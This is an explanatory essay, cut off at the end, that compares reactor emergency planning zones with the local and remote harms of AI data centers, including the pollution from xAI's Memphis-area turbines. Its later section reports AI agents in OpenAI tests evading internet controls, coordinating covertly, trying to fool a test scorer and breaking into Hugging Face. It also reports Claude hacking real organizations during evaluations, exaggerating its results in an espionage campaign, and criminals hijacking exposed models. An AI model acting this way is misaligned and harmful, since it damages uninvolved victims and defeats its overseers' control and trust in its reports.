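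The dose from a design basis accident would probably not exceed even the stricter guide beyond 50 miles. A severe core melt could contaminate food farther away, but the task force expected that the wind would shift and much of the solid material would fall to the ground before the cloud traveled that far.

A reactor has two zones because radioactive material can reach people in two ways, and the dose falls to the relevant guide level at a different distance for each. The radius of each zone therefore depends on the route of exposure as well as on the reactor.

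### From advice to law

When the report came out in December 1978, neither agency had adopted its recommendations. The following year, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Farnum and colleagues note that no specific requirements for planning outside a plant's boundary existed before the accident, and that the two zones entered the NRC's regulations shortly afterward. The NRC could set different zone sizes, case by case, for gas-cooled reactors and those producing less than 250 megawatts of heat.

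The NRC has no authority over state and local governments, so it enforces the zones through the plant's license. If a zone extends beyond the site, the NRC must decide whether the plans for the surrounding area are adequate. It bases that decision partly on the findings of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which reviews those plans.

### What officials do inside a zone

Officials must first be able to reach people. They have traditionally used a network of fixed sirens, with crews who travel set routes to warn residents if the sirens fail. FEMA now also runs a national system that sends alerts to mobile phones, radio, television and weather radios at the same time.

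If the plant declares a general emergency, the NRC's highest alert level, officials in the 10-mile zone promptly begin protective actions as a precaution, without waiting for measurements. They can tell people to stay indoors or to leave. The NRC warns that a hasty evacuation can do more harm than good when the likely radiation dose is small. Plant operators therefore estimate in advance how long an evacuation would take, and use the estimate when they recommend actions to officials.

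Potassium iodide fills the thyroid with ordinary iodine, so it absorbs less radioactive iodine. It does not protect against other radioactive materials. States and local authorities decide whether to stockpile the pills or hand them out beforehand. The NRC's *Task CH4*, a review of the lessons of Chernobyl, left that policy in place. Soviet authorities gave the pills to schoolchildren within about six hours of the Chernobyl accident and to the whole town of Pripyat the next morning, and reported no serious side effects.

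In the 50-mile zone, farmers can put their cows on stored feed, and officials can test food and water and keep contaminated supplies off the market. The plans also cover dairies that process milk from the zone, including those outside it.

A company must hold a successful exercise before it loads fuel into a new reactor, and plants hold further exercises once they are running. The public does not have to take part. The task force saw no need for special fallout shelters, stockpiles of clean clothing or new medical facilities. It mainly wanted communication, training and decisions made in advance, which is partly why it expected the zones to add little to the cost of the planning already under way.

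### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the case for larger zones

The 1986 Chernobyl accident called the American distances into question. Soviet authorities evacuated about 135,000 people from within 18 miles of the plant, and governments as far away as Scandinavia and Western Europe restricted food. The NRC concluded that the accident revealed no apparent deficiency in US planning, mainly because officials can extend their response beyond the zones if needed, using the zones as a base. The Soviets seemed to have had no plan for the site, yet they carried out a large evacuation that the NRC considered generally effective.

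The Soviet experience is weak support for relying on improvisation. The evacuation of Pripyat's 45,000 residents began about 36 hours after the release, and about 24,000 people in the most contaminated areas received an estimated 35 to 55 rem. The nearby towns were also fortunate that the cloud at first rose high into the air, which kept early doses close to the plant relatively low and left much more time to evacuate than a low cloud would have.

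The objection returned after the accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service's *Petition for Rulemaking to Improve Emergency Planning Regulations* (2012), which 37 other groups joined, asked the NRC to extend the 10-mile zone to 25 miles and the food zone from 50 miles to 100, and to add a 50-mile zone between them with lighter requirements. The petitioners argued that both accidents had been more severe and affected a much larger area than the NRC's rules allowed for. They added that American reactors were aging and that many more people now lived near them. They also wanted exercises to include natural disasters, which can damage a plant and disrupt an evacuation at the same time.

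The NRC did not adopt these distances, and its rules in 2026 still used 10 and 50 miles. The disagreement is mainly about how well officials could extend their response into areas without detailed plans. They might manage it in a sparsely populated area, but the petitioners' case is strongest for a suburb 15 miles from a plant, where officials would have to warn and move a great many people. Both sides accept that the danger declines with distance, but they disagree about how much area a severe accident would affect and how much of it needs a detailed plan.

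### A zone that scales with the reactor

The fixed distances suited the large water-cooled plants of the 1970s. A small reactor holds less radioactive material, and some newer designs would release it slowly in an accident, giving people more time to respond. In November 2023 the NRC published a rule, 10 CFR 50.160, that lets companies base the size of the zone on the facility's design. It covers small modular reactors that produce less than 1,000 megawatts of heat, reactors that do not use ordinary water as a coolant, and some facilities that do not generate power, such as plants that make medical isotopes.

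A company estimates where a person could receive more than 1 rem in the 96 hours after a release begins. The NRC's guide to the rule, *Performance-Based Emergency Preparedness* (2023), connects both numbers to EPA guidance, under which the early phase of an emergency lasts about four days. The company must consider the source term, how likely each accident is, how quickly it develops and the possible weather. It must also consider whether people in the area would need protection so promptly that officials should decide on it in advance.

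Suppose a reactor's site boundary is a quarter of a mile from the reactor, and a person standing there would receive 8 rem over the 96 hours. If the dose is inversely proportional to distance to the power of 1.5, it drops to 1 rem at 1 mile, four times as far out. If better fuel cuts the release to a tenth, the dose at the boundary is 0.8 rem, below the 1-rem threshold, and the zone can shrink to the site. These numbers are illustrative, and a real application would need to cover many accidents and weather conditions.

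Farnum and colleagues had proposed a simpler version of this approach in a 2011–2012 study for the NRC. If the dose at the site boundary was below 1 rem, there would be no zone outside the site. Otherwise the zone would extend to the first distance, out of 2, 5 and 10 miles, at which the dose fell below 1 rem, with a maximum of 10 miles. Under their scheme, the first version of the example reactor would have a 2-mile zone and the second would have none.

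If no emergency planning zone extends beyond the site, the NRC does not require FEMA to find that the surrounding communities have adequate plans. This is already the case for research reactors and spent fuel storage sites. Local emergency services would still respond to an accident, using their general plans for other disasters.

The 2023 rule does not require a separate food zone for the reactors it covers. The NRC reasoned that contaminated food is a slower danger than a passing radioactive cloud, and that federal and state agencies have become much better since the 1970s at finding contaminated food and taking it off the market. A company must still describe in its emergency plan how it would help protect the food supply. Farnum and colleagues pointed to the large recalls after E. coli and salmonella outbreaks, which authorities managed without drawing a zone around the source in advance.

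### The 2026 proposals

In July 2026 the NRC proposed to open this flexible approach to every reactor, including the large plants that now have 10-mile zones. The zone would generally extend 2 to 10 miles. A reactor that produces less than 300 megawatts of heat could set its zone at the site boundary without an extensive analysis, and any company could ask for a case-by-case decision. The proposal would remove the fixed 50-mile zone, but emergency plans would still have to cover food and water.

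The NRC bases the smaller distances on several decades of accident studies, which it says show the 1978 analysis was too pessimistic. It also proposes to narrow the zone's purpose. In 1978 the zone covered the area where the dose from a design basis accident might exceed the protective action guides. Under the proposal, it would focus on people who could receive a dose high enough to make them ill soon afterward, and who therefore need officials to act at once. For lower doses, which may slightly raise a person's risk of cancer years later, officials would more often wait for information about the accident before deciding whether to move people.

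Waiting makes sense when an accident develops slowly, because an unnecessary evacuation can injure people. It is riskier when an accident develops fast or when plant staff cannot estimate the release. The NRC notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency recommends taking urgent action before a release only within about 2 to 3 miles of large reactors. That zone is meant to prevent severe radiation injuries, so the comparison supports the smaller distance only if one also accepts the narrower purpose. The 2012 petitioners had already argued that one of the main studies behind the proposal, the State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses, underestimated the consequences of an accident.

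The NRC also acknowledges that these calculations are imprecise. For doses below 25 rem, the distance at which a given dose occurs can vary by kilometers between analyses. If a zone's radius is less than 2 miles, the uncertainty may be as large as the radius. The 1-rem line should therefore not be treated as exact, but a company should also be cautious about claiming that the line falls just inside its fence.

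Existing plants could apply for a smaller zone if the state, local and tribal authorities agreed. Applicants for new plants would no longer have to submit those authorities' response plans, and would instead describe how they had coordinated with the authorities. The proposal would also drop the requirement to update evacuation time estimates between censuses when the local population grows.

A separate NRC proposal, *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026), published in May, would create a faster licensing route for microreactors, with safety requirements in proportion to the hazard. Microreactors produce between a few kilowatts and several tens of megawatts, well below the July proposal's 300-megawatt threshold for a site-boundary zone. The NRC compares them to research reactors, some of which already operate on university campuses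 in densely populated areas.

Neither proposal appears to have been final in October 2026, judging by ExecutiveGov's account of the rule on test data. Campbell reports a final rule from November, but it concerns hearing procedures. The executive order set a November 23 deadline for the microreactor rule, but it is unclear whether the NRC met it.

### What a radius depends on

The 1978 zones, the 2023 rule and the 2026 proposals differ in their distances, but all of them need a dose that falls as one moves away from the reactor. If the dose at the site boundary is D, the threshold for action is T, and the dose falls with distance to the power a, then:

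zone radius = boundary distance × (D / T)^(1/a)

For the example reactor, D is 8 rem, T is 1 rem and a is 1.5, which gives a radius of 1 mile. If the dose fell more slowly, the same reactor would need a larger zone. The radius would be 2 miles if a were 1, 16 miles if a were 0.5, and about 1,000 miles if a were 0.25.

If a were zero, the harm would be the same at every distance and the formula would have no solution. The harm would exceed the threshold either everywhere, leaving the zone without an edge, or nowhere, leaving no zone at all. A more accurate estimate of the harm or a stricter threshold would not help, because the harm would still not decline with distance. A regulator could draw a 10-mile circle around such a facility, but people just outside it would be in as much danger as people just inside.

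## Which harms of a data center do fall off with distance?

Some of a data center's harms decline with distance, so a regulator could set a meaningful boundary around it. Its generators give off exhaust, its cooling equipment makes noise, its batteries can catch fire, and it may compete with its neighbors for water. The best-measured example is the power supply for the Memphis, Tennessee, computing sites of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which is now part of SpaceX and also called SpaceXAI.

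The first Memphis site, Colossus 1, began operating in September 2024. Colossus 2 followed in late 2025. Its computers are in Memphis, but their electricity comes from gas turbines about 1.5 kilometers away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi.

### Exhaust from the turbines

xAI began bringing turbines to Southaven on trailers in August 2025 and had nearly 70 there a year later. Burning gas produces nitrogen oxides, including nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs. Only 14 of the turbines had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust.

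In *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) used two satellites to measure nitrogen dioxide around xAI's turbines. From April to July 2026, the level within 5 kilometers was about 50% higher than on the same days in the previous two years, after allowing for changes in the surrounding area. This was the most unusual increase among 656 urban locations in the United States. The pollution extended downwind, built up when the wind was weak and grew as xAI added turbines. Two older power plants nearby would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause the increase.

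The increase fell by half at about 3.9 kilometers. On the curve Qiang and colleagues fitted, it halves again with every further 3.9 kilometers, which would leave about 6% of the increase at 10 miles (16 kilometers). These distances are approximate because each satellite pixel is several kilometers wide. About 116,000 people live in the area with a marked increase. Two-thirds of them live in Tennessee, although Mississippi authorized the turbines.

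The same exhaust also harms people much farther away. Over several hours, its nitrogen oxides turn into fine particles, which the wind can carry across several states. Qiang and colleagues estimate that these particles cause about 4.4 premature deaths a year, half of them more than about 150 kilometers from the site. The added risk to each person at that distance is tiny, but a great many people are exposed. Turbine exhaust is a local hazard in the sense that a person is safer farther away, but a 10-mile circle around the site would miss at least half of the estimated deaths.

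### The dispute over the evidence

Researchers agree that the Southaven turbines polluted the air but disagree about how much. In *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space*, Gauld, Varon and colleagues (2026) estimate that the turbines emitted an average of 870 kilograms of nitrogen oxides an hour after February 2026. Qiang and colleagues estimate about 216 kilograms an hour from April to July, based on the turbine models and their operating hours. If deaths rise in proportion to emissions, the higher estimate implies about 18 deaths a year.

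Gauld and colleagues estimated the emissions from satellite images. They multiplied their first result by 1.78, because the same method had underestimated emissions at seven power plants with monitors in their stacks. Even without this correction, their figure would be more than twice the lower estimate. Their figure implies that turbines without SCR emitted 0.93 kilograms per megawatt-hour if they all ran at full capacity, and more if they did not. Tests of two similar turbines elsewhere found less than 0.4. Gas deliveries to the site, combined with test results like these, suggest emissions of 181 to 309 kilograms per hour.

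The lower estimate therefore seems more likely if the turbines were working as they did in the tests. They may not have been, and Mississippi did not require continuous monitors that could show whether they were.

Batbaatar and colleagues, in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, studied neighborhoods 2.5 and 6.8 miles from Colossus 1. Their model predicted an increase of about 1% in fine particles, and satellite measurements of particles showed no significant change. TIME reports an analysis by University of Tennessee researchers in which peak nitrogen dioxide rose by 79% around the data center, while the average rose by only 3%. These findings are compatible because the two teams mostly looked at different pollutants and different distances, and pollution can peak sharply beside the turbines while the average a few miles away changes little.

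The Memphis result also depends on what xAI told regulators. According to The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don’t affect air quality if company’s claims are*, the model used the company's application for 15 permanent turbines, although the site had more than 30. A laboratory later measured levels close to the model's predictions for several pollutants, but only over two days. Batbaatar and colleagues caution that their results apply to normal operation and could change with the equipment.

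The 41 permanent turbines that xAI plans for Southaven have prompted a similar argument. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the plant, commissioned a study that estimated $30 million to $44 million in health damages a year (*New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution*, 2026). Mississippi's regulator said the plant could meet every air quality standard, the Memphis Flyer reports. Both claims could be true, because fine particles can do harm at levels below the legal limit.

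### What an air permit controls

The Clean Air Act requires a company to get a permit before it builds a major source of air pollution. The company must show that its emissions will not cause the surrounding air to violate air quality standards, and the permit limits those emissions. This analysis is somewhat like the dose calculation for a reactor, but it leads to a limit on the exhaust instead of a minimum distance from houses. Earthjustice, whose lawyers are suing xAI, says the Southaven plant is half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school.

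The permit issued for the permanent turbines in March 2026 requires SCR and continuous monitoring. The temporary turbines had no such permit. Mississippi treated them as mobile because they stayed on their trailers, and the civil rights group NAACP sued in April. On October 30 a federal judge ruled that they were not mobile sources under the state's air quality plan and let the lawsuit proceed, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. She had not yet decided whether to grant an injunction while the case continued. ProPublica reports an earlier dispute over the turbines at Colossus 1, which the Southern Environmental Law Center considered illegal and the county health department did not.

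Even a regulator that follows the rules may have little reason to require cleaner equipment on a turbine that will stay only briefly. Qiang and colleagues calculate that SCR on a new turbine takes 9 to 10 years to prevent enough damage to justify its cost, but federal rules define a temporary turbine as one that stays at a site for no more than two years. Over 30 years, each dollar spent on SCR would prevent about $1.50 in damage, but less than 30 cents of that would be in Mississippi. Qiang and colleagues propose that the same emission standard apply to a turbine at every site it moves to, which would address both problems without setting a distance.

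### Noise, fire and water

Noise falls with distance, by about 6 decibels each time the distance from a small source in open air doubles. EPRI's *Advanced Nuclear Technology* (2025), a guide from a research institute for the electricity industry, says that noise outside a data center can reach 55 to 85 decibels, mostly from cooling equipment. It treats levels below 55 to 65 decibels near homes as a small impact. If the noise were 85 decibels at 50 meters, at that rate it would fall to 67 at 400 meters and 55 at 1.6 kilometers. Walls and hills can shorten these distances, while low-pitched sounds tend to carry farther.

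Turbines add to the noise. A woman who lives near the Southaven plant told the Mississippi Free Press that she could feel it "rattling your eardrums". State and local rules usually limit noise, often with a lower limit at night, and zoning can require a setback, a minimum distance between the equipment and the property line. Setbacks are the closest equivalent to a reactor's distance rules in this part of the law, but the distances are usually much shorter. A company can also meet a noise limit with quieter fans or a wall.

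The heat and explosions from a battery fire mainly threaten people on or next to the site, but the toxic smoke can travel farther. In January 2025, officials evacuated more than 1,000 people around a burning battery plant in Moss Landing, California. That plant stored power for the grid and was far larger than most data centers' backup batteries. The International Fire Code, a model code that many states have adopted, generally requires large outdoor batteries to be at least 10 feet from buildings, roads and property lines. It also has rules for fire detection, ventilation and spacing batteries so that a fire is less likely to spread from one to the next.

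The effects of a data center's water use spread through rivers, aquifers and pipes, so straight-line distance is a poor guide to who will suffer. A family 20 miles downstream that depends on the same river may be harmed more than a next-door family with a separate supply. The relevant rules are water rights, withdrawal and discharge permits, and the local utility's terms of service. Equipment can reduce this harm too. Some data centers use dry cooling, which needs little water, and Fortune (2025) reports that xAI was spending $80 million on a water recycling plant in Memphis.

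### When data centers drop off the grid

A data center can also disturb the electrical grid. An incident review by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes an event on July 10, 2024, when equipment failed on a high-voltage line in the eastern United States and caused six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centers in the area switched to backup power to protect their computers, and about 1,500 megawatts of demand disappeared almost at once. Voltage and frequency rose because power plants were suddenly producing more than customers were using, and operators had to bring the voltage down.

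The grid stayed up that day, but a larger loss of demand could trip power plants and cause blackouts. A single campus may soon be able to cause a loss of this size. Gauld and colleagues put the demand of Colossus 2's computers at nearly 1,000 megawatts, although dedicated turbines supply that power.

A power disturbance caused by a data center spreads across a region through electrical connections. A town 100 miles away on the same network could lose power while a hospital next to the data center kept running on its own generators. Moving the data center 10 miles out of town would do little to prevent this if it stayed on the same lines. Grid operators and utilities can instead set conditions for connecting to the network, such as requiring a data center to stay connected during a brief voltage dip and to reconnect gradually after a longer one.

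### When the neighbor is a reactor

Technology companies have become interested in building reactors beside data centers because reactors provide steady, low-carbon power. The nuclear distance rules apply at such a site only because of the reactor. The exclusion area, low-population zone and emergency planning zone would be the same size if the reactor powered a steel mill.

When a data center is built near a reactor, the reactor's siting and emergency planning rules also protect the data center's staff. EPRI's guide notes that part of the data center could legally be inside the exclusion area, but the reactor's operator would then have some control over activities there. The guide recommends building outside that area. Building inside the emergency planning zone is less of a problem, although the emergency plan would have to cover the data center's workers and could slightly disrupt its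 operations. The workers would also count toward the population density around the reactor, with 200 people on a 40-hour week counting as about 48 residents.

The data center can also be a hazard to the reactor. EPRI advises reactor developers to identify hazardous facilities within 5 miles, and a data center might be one because of its fuel tanks, gas lines or hydrogen fuel cells. Exhaust from its diesel generators or smoke from a large fire could reach the reactor's control room and make it hard for operators to stay there. Distance protects the reactor from these hazards, but they still come from fuel and smoke.

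The best location for a data center may also differ from the best location for a reactor. A data center benefits from fiber-optic lines and nearby users, which are easier to find in developed areas. For initial site screening, EPRI suggests keeping a reactor at least 4 miles from a town of 25,000 and 30 miles from a city of a million. A company that wants both facilities on one campus must find a site that suits the reactor, which could push the data center away from a city for reasons unrelated to AI.

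### Do these harms justify nuclear-style siting?

The case for a distance rule is strongest for the turbines. They raised pollution most in the nearest neighborhoods, and xAI could have exposed fewer people to that increase by putting them in a less populated area. A regulator could also calculate a radius within which to prohibit homes. For example, if the added nitrogen dioxide beside the turbines were eight times what the regulator would accept, and it halved every 3.9 kilometers, the radius would be 11.7 kilometers.

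Cleaner equipment could make a setback unnecessary. Qiang and colleagues estimate that adding SCR to every turbine that lacks it would prevent 88% of the deaths, because it would cut nitrogen oxide emissions by about the same proportion. In the example, the pollution beside the turbines would fall just below the acceptable level. SCR would also help people 150 kilometers away, whom no practical setback could protect.

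Reactor siting rules guard against a rare accident, whereas turbine exhaust is an everyday emission that a regulator can measure and limit. A gas explosion or battery fire is more like a reactor accident and may justify a setback and an evacuation plan, but fire departments already plan for such accidents at other industrial sites.

All these harms depend on a data center's power, fuel and equipment. A cluster running weather models would do the same harm as one training a frontier model if both used the same amount of electricity from the same turbines. A large training run may cause sharper swings in power demand than other workloads, but a utility can measure and limit the swings without knowing what the computers are doing. Frontier models also tend to need very large clusters, so the race to build these models has probably made local pollution worse. Limits on tons of exhaust, decibels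 or megawatts would address that pollution directly, and would apply equally to a weather service of the same size.

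## Where do the harms done by a frontier AI model occur?

Exhaust, noise and fire start at the data center because the fuel and machinery are there. A frontier model does harm through what people or software do with its output, which can happen far from the chips that produced it. For each case, we can ask about the location of the computer running the model, the actor (whoever or whatever chose the target), and the victim.

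Harm can spread beyond a cluster in three ways. People can use a model over a network to attack others. Someone can copy the weights and run them on different computers. An AI agent, a model with tools that let it carry out many steps on its own, can break into outside systems that nobody told it to attack. AI companies have documented cases of network misuse and of agents breaking into outside systems. The evidence about copied weights comes mostly from models whose developers published the weights.

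### Misuse over a network

In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, noticed suspicious activity on some of its accounts. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organizations in several countries, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Human operators picked the targets and approved the major steps, and Claude did about 80% to 90% of the work in between. Anthropic confirmed a few successful break-ins and found that Claude had often exaggerated its results, for example by reporting passwords that did not work.

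The victims were in several countries. Anthropic assessed with high confidence that the operators were a group sponsored by the Chinese state, but this is the company's own judgment, and it does not establish where the operators were. Anthropic did not say where the computers running Claude were. They may have been in more than one place, since a company can serve the same model from many data centers.

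Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the campaign as it identified them, over about ten days. It could do this because the operators depended on its service. They would not have needed accounts if they had had a copy of the weights.

### Copied weights

None of the cases here involves stolen weights, but some companies publish their models' weights, which shows what people can do with a copy. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people can run such a model on their own hardware and remove its safety constraints, and that its developer has little idea what they are doing with it. In a July 2026 letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued that the same freedom helps people defend themselves.

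While investigating a break-in, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, needed a model to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. The commercial models it tried first refused because the records looked like an attack. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. By then, the location of the cluster that had trained GLM-5.2 made no difference to what the model could do, and an attacker with the same weights could also have run it without that cluster.

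An attacker can also use a copy on someone else's computer without the owner's knowledge. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Criminals instructed it to break into other systems, working for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. They were looking for models on poorly protected private servers as well as companies' paid accounts with commercial providers. If the decoy had been a real model, the criminals, the computer's owner and the victims could have been in three different countries. The decoy did not carry out the instructions, so this is evidence of an attempt, not of harm to a particular victim.

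In this evidence, theft of a frontier company's weights is still a forecast, although there are signs that it could happen. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that some OpenAI staff had long thought outsiders could fairly easily get sensitive information about the company's technology. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer and charged him with hiding a recorder in an executive conference room. The charge does not involve weights, and OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. Empty land around the cluster would not stop an employee from carrying weights out of the company or someone from copying them over a network.

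### Agents that break into outside systems

The break-in that Hugging Face was investigating had begun in a test at OpenAI. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company was measuring how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It had left off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products to see what the models could do. Agents in the test got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and July 13, without any person telling them to.

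OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack. The researchers had only six days at OpenAI, and the company could redact non-public information from their report, but they accepted no payment from it.

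Accounts differ on what the agents were after. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. On both accounts, the agents attacked Hugging Face because of information it might hold.

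The damage was limited. The agents ran code on 41 of the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, according to the technical report OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download.

OpenAI ran the test on its own infrastructure, but did not say in its August post where the cluster was. The agents also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and used it as a base for further attacks, so part of the attack came from computers other than those running the model. The targets were also spread out. OpenAI says the agents collected credentials from Hugging Face servers in four regions. When Hugging Face first disclosed the break-in on July 16, it did not know which model was responsible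 or where that model was running.

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude broke into the real systems of three organizations in six of those runs. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that helped run the tests, had left the connection open.

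Each organization became a victim for a different reason. One had a website whose domain name matched the name of the fictional company Claude was supposed to attack. Claude extracted credentials and gained access to a database containing several hundred rows of the organization's data, the most serious impact Anthropic found. Another, which Claude had not been looking for, was a security company that routinely installs newly published software to check it for malware. Claude had published a harmful software package, which was publicly available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including the security company's scanner. In the remaining case, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one, and stopped once it worked out that the target was real.

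These cases are unlikely to be the last. According to ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, it emerged in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked an Australian national healthcare database. The table summarizes the locations in the cases above.

| Case | Computer running the model | Actor that chose the target | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | Anthropic's service, location not stated | Human operators whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state | About 30 targets in several countries, a handful of them breached |
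| Hijacked models, 2026 | A stranger's server or paid account | Criminals and the model they meant to hijack, location unknown | None confirmed |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | OpenAI's own infrastructure, location not stated | Agents in OpenAI's test | Hugging Face, with servers in four regions |
| Anthropic's tests, 2026 | Computers set aside for testing, location not stated | Claude | Three organizations, plus other systems that ran the package |

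### Would distance weaken these attacks?

Distance from a reactor protects people in three ways. It dilutes the hazard, gives them time to act, and lets a regulator choose a site where fewer people would be exposed. We can use the documented cases to test whether each of these protections applies to a compute cluster.

Air dilutes a radioactive cloud as it spreads. In the 1962 siting calculation, the dose 10 kilometers from the reactor was about a thirty-second of the dose at 1 kilometer. A harmful program sent over a network arrives unchanged, so it works as well on a computer across an ocean as on one across the street.

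Distance slows an attack only slightly. A signal takes roughly 0.3 seconds to travel to the far side of the world and back. Schneier on Security quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 attacker actions over four and a half days. If each action had needed one such round trip and the agents had acted one at a time, the delay would have totaled 17,600 × 0.3 = 5,280 seconds, or about an hour and a half, which is less than 2% of the attack's duration. The real delay would have been shorter because hundreds of agents were working in parallel.

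The chance of a successful attack depended on the target's security. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. Anthropic says its models got into all three organizations with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. A company with strong passwords would have been safer at any distance from the cluster.

Distance from an AI agent could be measured in network barriers instead of miles, but a regulator could not use that measure to draw a zone on a map. The developer's systems would in a sense be the closest, because an agent has to get through its developer's own controls before it can attack anyone else. The July attack only partly fits the idea that danger is diluted over this kind of distance. The agents did compromise one of OpenAI's internal services in June, before they attacked Hugging Face, but they broke into Hugging Face about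 a week before they gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster.

### Would distance give people time to act?

In the 1978 planning study, a radioactive cloud took one to four hours to travel 10 miles, so people farther away had longer to leave or take shelter. A signal in a fiber-optic cable covers 10 miles in less than a ten-thousandth of a second. Moving an AI cluster 10,000 kilometers farther from the people its model could harm would give them about a twentieth of a second more.

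There was still time to act in some of these cases, but how much depended on how long the attack took and how soon somebody noticed. OpenAI's agents regained access to the internet on July 8, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI did not detect the suspicious activity until July 19, so it made no use of those three days. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because the company had studied the incident before improving its monitoring.

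An alert also helps only if people respond to it. A monitoring tool had already flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research environment on June 27. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff traced the activity to the same kind of test and to agents using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call responders advised that stopping the run was unnecessary.

The other cases took very different amounts of time. The harmful software package ran on 15 systems within about an hour. Anthropic's incidents began in April, but the company found them only in late July, and the two affected organizations it managed to reach had not noticed anything. A day's warning would have helped a victim in Australia as much as one next door to the cluster, provided that somebody knew whom to warn. Officials near a reactor can tell from the wind which towns are in danger, but nobody could have warned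 the security company about Claude's package, because Claude had not picked that company as a target.

### Would a remote site expose fewer people?

The third benefit of distance depends on how many of the potential victims live near the facility. Suppose 300,000 people live within 10 miles of a cluster, and the potential victims of its models are the world's internet users, of whom there are about 6 billion. Suppose also that each of them is equally likely to be harmed, and to the same degree. The share of the expected harm inside the circle is then:

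300,000 / 6,000,000,000 = 1 / 20,000

If misuse of the models caused 1,000 serious losses a year, we would expect 0.05 of them inside the circle, or one every 20 years. Moving the cluster to an empty desert would not change the expected total, because the 300,000 former neighbors would still be on the internet and face the same risk. Even if the move protected all of them completely, the expected total would only drop to 999.95 a year.

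The example assumes that the cluster runs the same workloads after it moves and that all the harm reaches people through networks. The population figures are assumed round numbers, and the table shows how the share changes with different figures.

| People within 10 miles | Potential victims | Share of expected harm inside the circle |
|---|---|---|
| 157,000 | 6 billion | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 300,000 | 8.2 billion (everyone in the world) | about 1 in 27,000 |
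| 300,000 | 6 billion | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 million | 6 billion | 1 in 6,000 |
| 300,000 | 340 million (roughly the US population) | about 1 in 1,100 |
| 3 million | 340 million | about 1 in 110 |

The first row uses the NRC's preferred density around a reactor, 500 people per square mile, which puts about 157,000 people within 10 miles. The cluster in the main example has nearly twice as many people within that distance, so it would fail the NRC's density test if it were a reactor. The row for the whole world may be more realistic than the one for internet users, because someone who never goes online can still suffer if a hospital loses its records. Even in the last row, which assumes that the cluster is in the middle of a large city and all the victims are Americans, more than 99% of the expected harm is outside the circle.

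Unlike the location of an AI model, the location of a reactor affects who is harmed in an accident. Most of the early deaths in the 1978 simulations were within 10 miles of the reactor, so moving it away from a town would have protected the people there.

### Victims are not evenly spread

The example wrongly treats all internet users as equally likely victims. The espionage campaign targeted large companies and government agencies, and criminals generally prefer victims with money or weak security. Many such organizations are in big cities, and so are many data centers. A cluster outside Washington, for instance, could have many federal agencies within 10 miles.

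We can adjust the calculation for this. Let n be the number of people inside the circle, N the total number of potential victims, and k the number of times more likely a person inside the circle is to be harmed than a person outside it. Then:

share inside the circle = kn / (kn + N − n)

If each of 300,000 neighbors has an expected loss 100 times that of each of 6 billion potential victims elsewhere (k = 100), about 0.5% of the expected losses fall inside the circle. For half to fall inside, k would have to be about 20,000.

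A regulator would also need to know why the neighbors were at greater risk. Suppose k is 100 near Washington because foreign spies are interested in federal agencies. If the company moved its cluster to Nevada, the spies would be just as interested in the agencies and could still reach them over the same networks. The agencies' risk would stay the same, although fewer of the expected victims would be near the cluster. Having many victims nearby therefore does not make the cluster a local hazard.

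In the documented cases, the reasons for choosing a victim had nothing to do with location. They included a matching domain name, a scanner that installed new software automatically, information about a test, and the secrets of a government agency. A conceivable exception is an agent that sabotages the cooling or power equipment at its own site and starts a fire, which would endanger neighbors more than anyone else. The danger would come from the fuel and batteries on the site, and a setback for those would protect neighbors equally well whether an agent or a careless technician started the fire.

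### A biological attack would be local somewhere else

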